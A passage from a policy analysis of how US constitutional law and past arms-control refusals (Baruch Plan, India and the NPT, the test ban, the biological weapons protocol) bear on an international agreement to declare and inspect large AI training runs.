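| Article II treaty | 67 senators, then both houses for the implementing law | Yes | Yes | Yes internationally; domestic effect depends on the implementing law |
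| Approval by both houses | House majority and 60 senators | Yes | Yes | Yes internationally; domestic effect depends on how Congress words the approval |
| Existing statutes | None | Probably, under the Defense Production Act | Only where companies consent | No, though the president could adopt each new figure by order |
| Sole executive agreement | None | Only what the government already knows | Government facilities, and companies that consent | No |
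| Political commitment | None | As a promise | As a promise | As a promise to consider each change |

Whichever route the president takes, the power to lower the threshold raises another constitutional problem, because Congress may lack the authority to let a foreign body change American law.

Without Congress, a president could set up a limited version of the agreement with China. Each government would collect declarations from its own companies, exchange summaries, and let visitors into its own computing centres. This would be worthwhile, but it would not include compulsory inspections of private data centres, where American companies train most of their largest models.

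### How easily a president could leave

The Constitution does not specify who can end a treaty. In the 19th century Congress and the president usually acted together, but during the 20th century presidents increasingly acted alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026). When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, but no majority agreed on a reason, and the Court did not decide whether Carter had the power to end the treaty. A federal judge dismissed a similar case after George W. Bush withdrew from a treaty on missile defences.

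According to Just Security, most American lawyers now think a president may withdraw from a treaty if international law permits it and neither Congress nor the Senate has set limits. The Justice Department went further in 2020, claiming that Congress cannot set limits at all. Congress disagreed in 2023, when it barred presidents from leaving NATO without either its approval or the Senate's. No court has ruled on whether Congress can set such limits, and a challenger might struggle to show that a withdrawal harmed them personally, as federal courts require.

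Trump tested this freedom again in January 2026, when he decided to leave the UN climate convention, among other agreements. The Senate had approved the convention unanimously in 1992, and no other country has left it. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, think the courts are unlikely to intervene. They also think a later president could probably rejoin without a new Senate vote, because the 1992 consent is still valid.

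An AI agreement would be just as easy to leave unless Congress restricted withdrawal, as it has for NATO, and even that restriction might not hold. This should reassure Americans who fear that they could never undo a treaty. Withdrawal, Nagel's remedy, is clumsy, but a US president can do it alone, usually after a period of notice. That gives China or Britain a reason to doubt an American promise, since they might open their data centres to inspectors and then see the next president leave the agreement and keep what the Americans had learned.

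Approval by both houses of Congress would give the agreement's other members somewhat more security. A president who withdrew from the agreement could not repeal the law implementing it, so American companies would still have to declare their training runs to the US government unless Congress had made that duty depend on membership. But a hostile administration could stop checking the declarations, and foreign inspectors would no longer have the right to check them.

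## Constitutional limits on inspections, speech rules and delegated rule-making

American courts could refuse to enforce some terms of an AI agreement even if it won every vote it needed in Congress. In the training-run agreement, the duty to declare large runs is the term least vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination and federal agencies already demand technical records from them in many industries. Inspections and a changeable threshold are harder to reconcile with the Constitution. Stricter treaties might also stop companies from publishing models or take their chips out of use, which would raise further constitutional problems.

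### Whether a treaty can override the Constitution

In 1916 the United States agreed with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect birds that migrate across the border. Lower courts had already struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds because they thought the matter belonged to the states. Congress passed a new law to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing it. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both the treaty and the law. It held that a treaty can reach matters that an ordinary act of Congress cannot, and that the powers reserved to the states did not prevent this.

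The ruling in *Missouri v. Holland* worried people who thought that a president and two thirds of the Senate could now use a treaty to do almost anything. The worry grew after 1945, when the UN began drafting human rights treaties. In the early 1950s Senator John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, proposed a constitutional amendment under which a treaty that conflicted with the Constitution would have no force. The amendment would also have let a treaty change American law only through legislation that Congress could have passed without the treaty, which would have undone the ruling. President Dwight Eisenhower opposed the amendment. In February 1954 the Senate rejected Bricker's text, then voted 60 to 31 for a milder version, which fell one vote short of the required two thirds.

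Bricker still got part of what he wanted. In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles promised that the administration would not join the UN's human rights covenants, in order to weaken support for the amendment. Opponents of AI treaties could have a similar effect without amending the Constitution if a president decided that a treaty was not worth the political conflict.

The Supreme Court answered Bricker's main fear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American sergeant, at an airbase in England. A military court tried her without a jury, under an agreement with Britain that gave American military courts jurisdiction over soldiers' families. The Supreme Court held that the military could not try civilian dependants for capital crimes in peacetime. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, said that no agreement with a foreign country could free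 the government from the Constitution's restraints. The conservative Heritage Foundation cites the case as authority that neither a statute nor a treaty can override specific constitutional guarantees.

*Reid* protects individual rights but leaves open how far a treaty can extend federal power over the states. The Court could have settled this in 2014 in the case of Carol Anne Bond, who had put toxic chemicals on the mailbox, door knob and car of a woman pregnant by Bond's husband. Prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) explains that the Court avoided the constitutional question by finding that Congress had not meant the law to cover an ordinary assault. Three justices would have limited the treaty power itself, according to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing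 Treaties*.

Even if a later Court overruled *Missouri v. Holland*, an AI agreement would probably survive. Developers buy chips from abroad and sell their models across the country, so Congress could regulate large training runs under its ordinary commerce power, even without a treaty. It could not order state police to carry out the inspections, but it would not need them. Scholars have discussed the question more than judges have. *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power* (2024) notes that since 2000 the Court has cited *Holland* in only six cases, while more than 1,000 law review articles have cited it.

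### Inspecting private data centres

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant when the owner of a workplace refused to let them in. They could get an *administrative warrant* without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that they had picked the business under a neutral inspection plan. The Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as mining and gun sales, but AI does not have that history.

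Congress had to make international inspections comply with these rules when the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Under the convention, inspectors routinely visit chemical plants that governments have declared. Any member can also request a *challenge inspection* of any site, declared or not, where it suspects a violation.

The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions, as President Bill Clinton (1997) noted in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In one condition, the U.S. Senate (1997) required a warrant whenever an owner refused entry. In another, it stated that nothing in the convention required or authorised anything the Constitution prohibits, "as interpreted by the United States". The Senate had used nearly the same sentence in 1986 for the treaty against genocide, one of the treaties that had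 alarmed Bricker's supporters.

Congress wrote the warrant rules into the 1998 implementing law, which is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. Officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. What happens next depends on the type of inspection:

- **Routine inspections.** The government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if officials show, among other things, that the plant has a duty to report under the law and that the inspectorate chose it by the convention's procedures. For all but the most dangerous chemicals, a site can receive only one routine inspection a year.
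- **Challenge inspections.** The government needs a criminal search warrant. It must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law, and describe exactly what inspectors will search.

Anyone who wilfully obstructs an authorised inspection breaks the law. Inspectors normally may not look at financial, pricing or research data, and no sample may leave the country for analysis.

The routine procedure would suit data centres that companies have declared. A judge could issue a warrant because a site has enough chips to exceed the threshold, without any suspicion that its owner is cheating. Undeclared sites would be harder to inspect. If China suspected a secret training run in Texas, an American judge would have to find probable cause, and China might have to reveal how it knew. The judge could refuse the warrant for lack of evidence even if the suspicion was correct.

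The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty anticipated this. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a government facing a challenge inspection to give as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional obligations on searches and property. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. It may not invoke its constitution to hide a violation. The compromise is sensible but has hardly been tested, because no member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

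Congress also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exemption the Fourth Amendment does not require. The treaty lets governments cover equipment and log off computers during a visit, but it gives them no general right to turn inspectors away, so a president who used this power could put the United States in breach. The same exemption could make an AI agreement meaningless, since a president could plausibly say that almost any leading data centre matters to national security, and China could adopt the exemption and make the same claim.

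Another part of the same U.S. Code title would limit a president who wanted to avoid Congress. It bars the government from requiring a company to waive its constitutional rights for the convention's purposes as a condition of getting a federal contract. No such rule yet covers AI, but a similar one would largely prevent a president from using federal contracts to bypass Congress.

Another objection is that international inspectors are not appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires for people who exercise significant federal authority. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012) reports that scholars have disagreed over whether the chemical weapons inspections violate the clause. The objection is weaker if the inspectors only observe and report, American officials accompany them, and American judges decide on the warrants. It would be much stronger against a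 foreign inspector with the power to shut down a training run.

### Restricting the publication of weights and research

The training-run agreement lets developers publish whatever they like, but a stricter treaty could ban them from releasing the weights of dangerous models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also restrict some AI research.

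Such rules could violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But a year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

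The courts have not settled whether model weights are speech. Nobody can read weights as an argument, so they resemble a machine part more than source code does. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and criticise their work. Even if weights are speech, courts might uphold a narrow restriction. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of TikTok's American business affected speech, but upheld the law, partly out of respect for the government's judgment about national security.

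A ban on releasing models that can help someone build a biological weapon therefore has a reasonable chance in court. A ban on publishing any large model would be easier to challenge, since it would cover many harmless ones. Limits on research papers would be the hardest to defend because papers are ordinary speech, and American courts very rarely let the government stop a publication in advance. In 1979, a federal judge blocked *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. Under *Reid*, a promise to China or anyone else would not lower the standard the government has to meet.

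### Seizing or idling chips

Some proposals would take chips away from their owners or keep them switched off. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, so confiscation would be expensive. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it demanded. The government would have to pay for chips too. At $30,000 each, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $300 million, and the largest AI companies own many times as many chips.

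Congress has set up a way to pay owners in a comparable field, atomic energy. If an owner thinks the government's offer for requisitioned equipment is too low, the U.S. Code's *Just compensation for requisitioned property* entitles the owner to 75% of the offer and allows a suit for more.

The US government might not have to compensate companies if it ordered them to leave their chips idle. During the Second World War it closed gold mines so that the miners would take more urgent work, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that it owed the owners no compensation because it had not taken possession of the mines. The outcome would be less certain for a long pause in peacetime. Courts usually weigh the owner's loss against the reason for the rule, and chips become obsolete so quickly that a pause of several years could destroy most of their value.

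Inspectors could also cause a loss by learning a company's secrets. Under the 1998 law, a chemical company can sue the United States if an international inspector takes or reveals its confidential information. Once the company presents enough evidence, the government has to disprove the claim. The government can then try to recover what it pays from the inspector's country. It must also normally impose sanctions for at least five years on any foreign government that knowingly helped with the leak. AI companies would probably demand at least as much protection, because their training methods could be worth more than the buildings being inspected.

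### A foreign body that can lower the threshold

Of the terms in the training-run agreement, rule-making by an international body raises the hardest sovereignty problem and is the least settled in law. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may let American agencies fill in the details of a law. The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress may let an international body do the same.

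A federal appeals court came close in 2006, in a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol bans it except for uses that the treaty's members agree are critical. In 2004 the members allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for 2005, of which 7,659 could be newly produced, and said that governments should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted all 7,659 tons, although American stocks seem to have been at least as large as the entire allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for ignoring the members' decision.

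The group lost *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that later decisions by the treaty's members were political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiation and not in American courts. He imagined a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. Nobody, he wrote, would say that this had changed American law. If the decisions were law, he added, Congress might have unconstitutionally handed lawmaking to an international body. He did not have to rule on that point because he could read the statute another way.

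On this reasoning, as under *Medellín*, a technical body that lowered the threshold would not by itself impose any duty on Americans. But the case does not fully settle the matter. The Protocol also lets its members make "adjustments", which tighten the limits for every member without a new ratification, and both sides in the case agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. A lower training threshold would look more like an adjustment. Congress defined the Protocol in American law to include adjustments, but when it ordered the EPA to phase out methyl bromide, it barred a schedule stricter than the Protocol's as it stood on 21 October 1998.

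In 1997 a cautious Senate accepted a similar power in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can add chemicals to the lists that determine what inspectors check. The Senate required a vote on formal amendments but not on each new chemical. Instead, the president must notify a Senate committee within ten days of a proposed addition, report on the likely effect on American industry, and consult the Senate about whether to object. In 2019 the members added Novichok nerve agents to the lists, with American support.

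Legal scholars disagree about how worrying such delegations are. In *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003), Curtis Bradley argued that they can move power to bodies outside the Constitution's checks and make it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible. He wanted courts to presume that an international body's decisions have no domestic force until Congress acts. In *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004), Edward Swaine agreed that these delegations differ from ordinary ones, because no single country controls a body with many members, but he thought this could be an advantage. American federalism divides power so that the national government cannot hold all of it, and an international body can check it further, so Swaine saw federalism as a reason to favour international delegations (Siegel 2008).

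Swaine's argument is somewhat persuasive for AI, since an outside body could make it harder for a president to secretly exempt a favoured company. But it does not address Rabkin's objection about accountability to voters. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, likewise thought that international delegations have a worse democratic deficit than domestic ones.

In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests, because Bradley's remedy does not stop the United States from joining anything. Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, reports that Bradley later concluded that the constitutional problems usually fade once one looks at what Congress and the courts have done, as with the chemical weapons warrants. Julian Ku, a stronger critic of international delegation, wrote in Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013) that most of these problems,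 though not all, could be handled this way.

The safest method for AI would be for an American agency to decide whether to adopt each new threshold. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to rely on a private company's calculations for a telephone subsidy because the agency kept the final decision. A foreign technical body could have a similar advisory role. However, the agency might reject a threshold that binds the United States internationally, and domestic law would then differ from the country's international commitment.

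### Which obstacles would stop an agreement

| Effect | Terms or objections |
|---|---|
| Would probably bar the term | Forced entry without consent or a warrant; a broad ban on publishing AI research; foreign orders that become American law automatically |
| Would shape the drafting | Warrants for inspections; a narrow definition of the weights that nobody may publish; payment for seized chips; American adoption of each new threshold |
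| Mainly political | The powers of the states; a presidential right to refuse inspections; dislike of any foreign influence over a threshold that Congress can reject |

The training-run agreement could avoid everything in the top row with careful wording. The published superintelligence draft would have more trouble because it restricts research and lets its technical body order changes during a training run. The entry on foreign orders is the least certain, since the Supreme Court has not ruled on the issue and a future Court could be more lenient than Judge Randolph.

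### Limits in Germany and Ireland

Courts in Europe have also limited governments' freedom to transfer authority. In June 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany could join the Lisbon Treaty, which reorganised the European Union, only after passing a stronger law on the role of its parliament. The court required German ministers to get parliament's approval before agreeing to changes under clauses that let EU governments alter voting rules or extend the Union's powers without a new treaty. It also held that Germany could not let the EU decide the extent of its own powers, and must keep enough control over matters such as criminal law, military force and public spending. Parliament passed the new law, and Germany ratified the treaty that September.

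Ireland's Supreme Court set a much stricter limit, in a case about an agreement that delegated very little. In 1987 Raymond Crotty, an economist, challenged the Single European Act, in which governments promised to consult one another on foreign policy and try to reach common positions. The court ruled three to two that the Irish government could not accept this part without a constitutional amendment, because doing so would give up some of the state's freedom to make its own foreign policy. Voters approved the amendment in a referendum that May. The court later read *Crotty* more narrowly, and in 2012 it let Ireland join the euro area's rescue fund without a referendum.

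Neither court ultimately forbade its country to join, but each decided who had to consent. A technical body with unlimited power to change training thresholds would be legally risky in both countries. That power would be easier to defend if the treaty limited how far the body could lower the thresholds, or if national parliaments voted on each reduction.

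## Past refusals of inspection and weapons control

The German and Irish governments wanted to join the treaties their courts examined. But in several disputes over weapons, a government or legislature refused to join. The results give some idea of what might follow a refusal over AI.

The refusals rested on different objections. A government may reject any foreign authority to inspect or punish it. It may find the terms unfair because they bind it more tightly than they bind others. Or it may doubt that inspectors would catch cheating. Better drafting can sometimes fix unfair terms or weak inspections, but it cannot satisfy a government that rejects all outside authority.

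### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the technology under international control. Most of the plan came from a State Department report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The financier Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, added punishments for violators. Acheson and Lilienthal had left these out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history.

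In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with far more power than anyone now at the UN asks for over AI:

- It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and bring the world's uranium and thorium under its control.
- It would license and inspect all other atomic work, and its staff would have free access.
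- It alone could do research on atomic explosives.
- No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment.

The line between dangerous and harmless work could be revised as science advanced, much like the threshold in the training-run agreement. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working. Baruch dismissed the sovereignty objection in advance, saying that the democracies would not accept "mouthings about narrow sovereignty, which is today's phrase for yesterday's isolation".

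Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a simple ban on atomic weapons instead. Nations would punish violators within their own borders, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from that July. The Otago Daily Times (1946) reported that Gromyko called sovereignty one of the cornerstones of the United Nations and said that weakening the veto could be fatal to it. At the end of July he said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection (N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*). The Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

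The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also complained that the plan was unfair and called it a device for keeping the American monopoly. He had a point, because other countries would have had to open their mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs. But the Americans also had a reason to want inspection first, since a country that disarmed first would have had little protection if the others cheated.

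Cables from Stalin's files show how Soviet leaders privately handled the question of international weapons control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes an October 1946 letter in which a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Stalin soon told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin did not expect President Truman to give up American weapons either.

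The Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The result shows why Moscow valued its veto, since it could expect to lose most votes without one. The plan then failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, set up in 1957, had much weaker powers than Baruch had wanted.

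*Cold War to Code War*, a paper by the campaign group ControlAI, cites the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. The cables support the narrower conclusion that Stalin had largely decided to refuse already, because he wanted a bomb and did not trust the Americans, and that sovereignty was a respectable public reason for refusing. He would probably have refused even a plan that left the veto in place.

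AI is fairly comparable to the atomic bomb in how visible its development is. Making a bomb required uranium and enormous plants, and training the largest models requires enormous data centres and chips that few companies can make. But governments ran the atomic plants, and private companies own most of the leading data centres, so an international authority would have to buy or seize them. Only one country had the bomb in 1946, while the United States and China both have advanced AI companies and many other countries have capable engineers. The bomb's danger was also beyond doubt after Hiroshima. BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments try to control them.

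Baruch asked for so much that his failure is only weak evidence that states would reject declarations and inspections. It is stronger evidence that timing matters, because a country that is catching up will suspect that an offer to freeze the technology is meant to keep it behind. China could see a limit on training runs that way if American companies already had the better models.

### India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

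The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, while all other members promise not to acquire any and accept inspections to prove it. India refused to join, and its delegate called the treaty's rules on peaceful nuclear explosions "atomic apartheid".

India's private reasons for rejecting the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly overlapped with its public ones. P. N. Haksar, the prime minister's secretary, set out the position in a top-secret telegram of 20 April 1968, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*. He objected that the treaty did nothing to stop the nuclear powers from building more bombs, might hamper peaceful nuclear energy, and subjected only the countries without weapons to inspection. He also worried about China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, was hostile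 to India and would not sign. India, he wrote, had "as much right to possess nuclear weapons as anybody else", although he called having them neither necessary nor desirable. He told the delegation not to overplay or underplay the Chinese threat, and not to mention Pakistan.

*NPT@50*, an archive study by the Indian defence institute IDSA, shows that Indian officials had decided not to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the final joint American and Soviet draft appeared. M. A. Husain, India's disarmament negotiator, advised against proposing amendments, because India might have to sign if others accepted them. He privately doubted that a treaty on the spread of weapons should also have to cover disarmament, but wanted India to keep arguing that it should, to justify the refusal. A committee of senior officials wanted India to vote for any stronger disarmament terms that others proposed,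 and then say that they did not go far enough.

India's complaint about inequality was true, but that doesn't show that India would have signed an equal treaty while China had the bomb. India's later conduct suggests that it did not object to inspection itself. It joined the chemical weapons ban, under which every member accepts inspectors, and in July 2001 its ambassador told negotiators he was confident they would agree on a protocol to strengthen the ban on biological weapons (*Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*, 2001).

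India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canadian experts had warned American diplomats in 1968 that India could produce up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. India called its test a peaceful nuclear explosion, although Husain had written six years earlier that the distinction between peaceful and military explosives was scientifically untenable.

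The countries that sold nuclear technology responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They later agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to any country other than the NPT's five nuclear powers unless it accepted inspections at all its nuclear sites. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group exempted India. India kept its weapons but promised to separate its civilian and military sites and open the civilian ones to international inspectors. It also promised to continue the moratorium on testing it had declared after a second series of tests in 1998.

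India got most of what it wanted, but only after more than three decades of restricted trade. A smaller country could not count on the same patience from its suppliers. The United States sought the exemption largely because it wanted India as a customer and as a partner against China, much as the Trump administration has courted India over AI.

AI chips could serve the same purpose as reactors and fuel did in India's case, since a few suppliers could refuse to sell them to countries outside an agreement. However, a nuclear programme needs special materials and a long-lived state organisation, while companies buy AI chips for ordinary business and can switch them to a different use overnight. Many more countries could also take part, since dozens of governments could afford the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, at about $300 million.

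The training-run agreement would avoid the NPT's most obvious unfairness because American and Chinese data centres would be open to inspectors too. A ban on larger models would restore that unfairness if it let today's leaders in AI keep the models they already had.

### The Senate and the nuclear test ban

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. It also provides for a worldwide network of monitoring stations and for short-notice inspections (Kimball, 1999, *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*).

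On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator answering "present". The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 needed for approval. Four Republicans voted for it and no Democrat voted against it. Opponents mainly argued that the treaty would make it harder to modernise American weapons, which concerns the loss of a national freedom, and that other countries would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

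Joe Biden, then a senator, told his colleagues that the vote was "about arms control, not just about this treaty", and credited a leading opponent with admitting as much, according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). Clinton was also on very bad terms with Senate Republicans, who had tried to remove him from office that February. But the 51 senators may have had many motives, and no document like Haksar's telegram shows which mattered most.

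The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reported that Clinton immediately promised to keep the United States' moratorium on testing. Every president since has kept it, and the country's last test was in 1992. North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed countries have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

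The monitoring stations have operated anyway, but inspectors can't. This mattered in February 2026, when the United States accused China of conducting a very small test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, which China denies. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, said that the seismic data are inconclusive and that short-notice inspections are unavailable because the treaty is not in force. The Senate had rejected the treaty partly because cheating would be hard to detect, and its decision helped prevent the inspections that would be the best way to check.

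The sceptics of 1999 were nonetheless right about the technical problem. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, says that China muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber, so much less of the shock reached distant sensors. In September 2026 the agency set off conventional explosives under Nevada to learn how to detect such tests (NNSA, 2026). Inspections might not have settled the question either, because a request needs support from 30 of the 51 members of the treaty organisation's executive council. By October the Trump administration was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*), which suggests that it did not think American sensors were enough.

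Training runs are harder to detect from a distance than all but the smallest nuclear tests. Seismometers can detect a large nuclear explosion from other continents. Satellites can find a large data centre and may show that it is using a lot of power, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An AI agreement would therefore depend more on inspectors than a nuclear test ban does. It would also have to cover private companies, whereas governments carry out nuclear tests and only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

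### The inspection protocol for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would require governments to declare relevant laboratories and factories and let international staff visit some of them.

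On 25 July 2001, after six and a half years of talks, the United States rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol and ruled out accepting an amended version. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued mainly that the protocol would be poor at detecting violations. He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of sites that could be relevant, and that these changed often. Countries could declare only some of them, and inspectors could visit only some of the declared sites, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not give accurate or complete information.

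Mahley's second argument was that visits and declarations could expose secrets. A visitor to a drug factory could learn its capacity, and so the size of its market, or copy an efficient arrangement of equipment. A company that hid things from visitors might look guilty, and a competitor could exploit the suspicion. The United States also had the largest declared programme of defence against biological attack, and its declarations might show an enemy what the country was preparing for. Mahley added that parts of the draft violated the Senate's conditions for ratification, which he had explained many times.

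He praised the chemical weapons ban, whose inspectors already visited American factories, and said that the United States supported every multilateral weapons agreement then in force. He did not claim that international inspection violated American sovereignty, but his argument about secrets was partly an objection to outside authority, because it concerned what outsiders could see and what they might do with it.

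Secrecy seems to have mattered more in private than in the public explanation. That September the New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects, including a small germ factory that the Pentagon had built from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials told the newspaper that keeping such projects secret had been a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

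Other experts thought that an imperfect protocol was better than none. According to a State Department release, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), former American ambassador James Leonard told Congress two weeks before the rejection that completing the protocol would improve American security despite its clear flaws. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks collapsed after Mahley's speech. The talks might have failed anyway, since at least one delegation wanted countries to abolish their separate export controls once the protocol took effect, which the United States would never have accepted.

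The convention's members are still bound by the ban, but they have no inspectorate and no agreed way to check on one another. In 2025 Trump proposed using AI to fill this gap. No one can know whether the protocol would have caught anyone. Mahley's criticism of random visits was strong, but inspectors can be useful without finding every violation. A government that hides a programme from them has to spend more and involve more people, any of whom might reveal it.

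Of the four cases, this one most resembles AI. Private firms own much of the equipment, harmless and dangerous work look alike, the technology changes quickly, and many countries can do the work. But Mahley also explained that inspections had worked better for chemicals because companies make the most important ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants. These plants need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive, so an undeclared one is suspicious in itself.

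The threshold largely determines whether AI is more like chemistry or biology in this respect. At 10²⁵ operations, the training-run agreement would cover large data centres, which inspectors could list and visit much as they do chemical plants. At 10²², which universities and small firms could reach, the number of possible sites would soon exceed Mahley's tens of thousands. Using the power to lower the threshold could therefore eventually make the inspections unworkable. The number of sites would also grow this large if developers learned to spread a large run over many small sites.

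Commercial secrets would be at least as great a problem as in biology, since an inspector who saw a company's training code could remember its methods without taking anything out of the building. To check the basic declaration, though, inspectors would mainly need to know how many chips had run and for how long. A treaty could limit them to that information, which would protect the code, but they could not then tell whether a run below the threshold was dangerous.

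### Restraint without joining

Critics of treaties can point out that governments often show restraint without joining one. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since its Senate rejected the test ban treaty, and India, which never signed it, has kept its own moratorium since 1998. France stayed out of the NPT until 1992 but promised in 1968 to act as if it had joined. Critics can also cite the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly ran a biological weapons programme.

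Restraint of this kind doesn't reduce a country's Westphalian sovereignty, but it has usually suited the country for other reasons. The United States had conducted more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests, so it already had more data than anyone else, and its laboratories could check its weapons with computer models and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. If everyone stopped testing, America would keep its lead. Other governments could also tell that it had stopped, because their own instruments would probably have detected a large American test.

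A government can also easily drop a promise it has made only to itself. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary quickly denied any such plan, and by late September 2026 the United States had not tested. No treaty in force barred it from testing underground. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in August 2026 that any new test could set off others and start an arms race.

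For AI, a government could disclose its companies' large training runs, report incidents and use common safety tests without joining an international agreement. These measures cost little and are useful even if other countries don't adopt them. A limit on training runs would be harder to maintain alone, because rivals could not tell whether the government was complying and would have little reason to limit their own runs in return. Its own companies would soon object to being the only ones restricted.

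## Past refusals of international courts, regulators and emission limits

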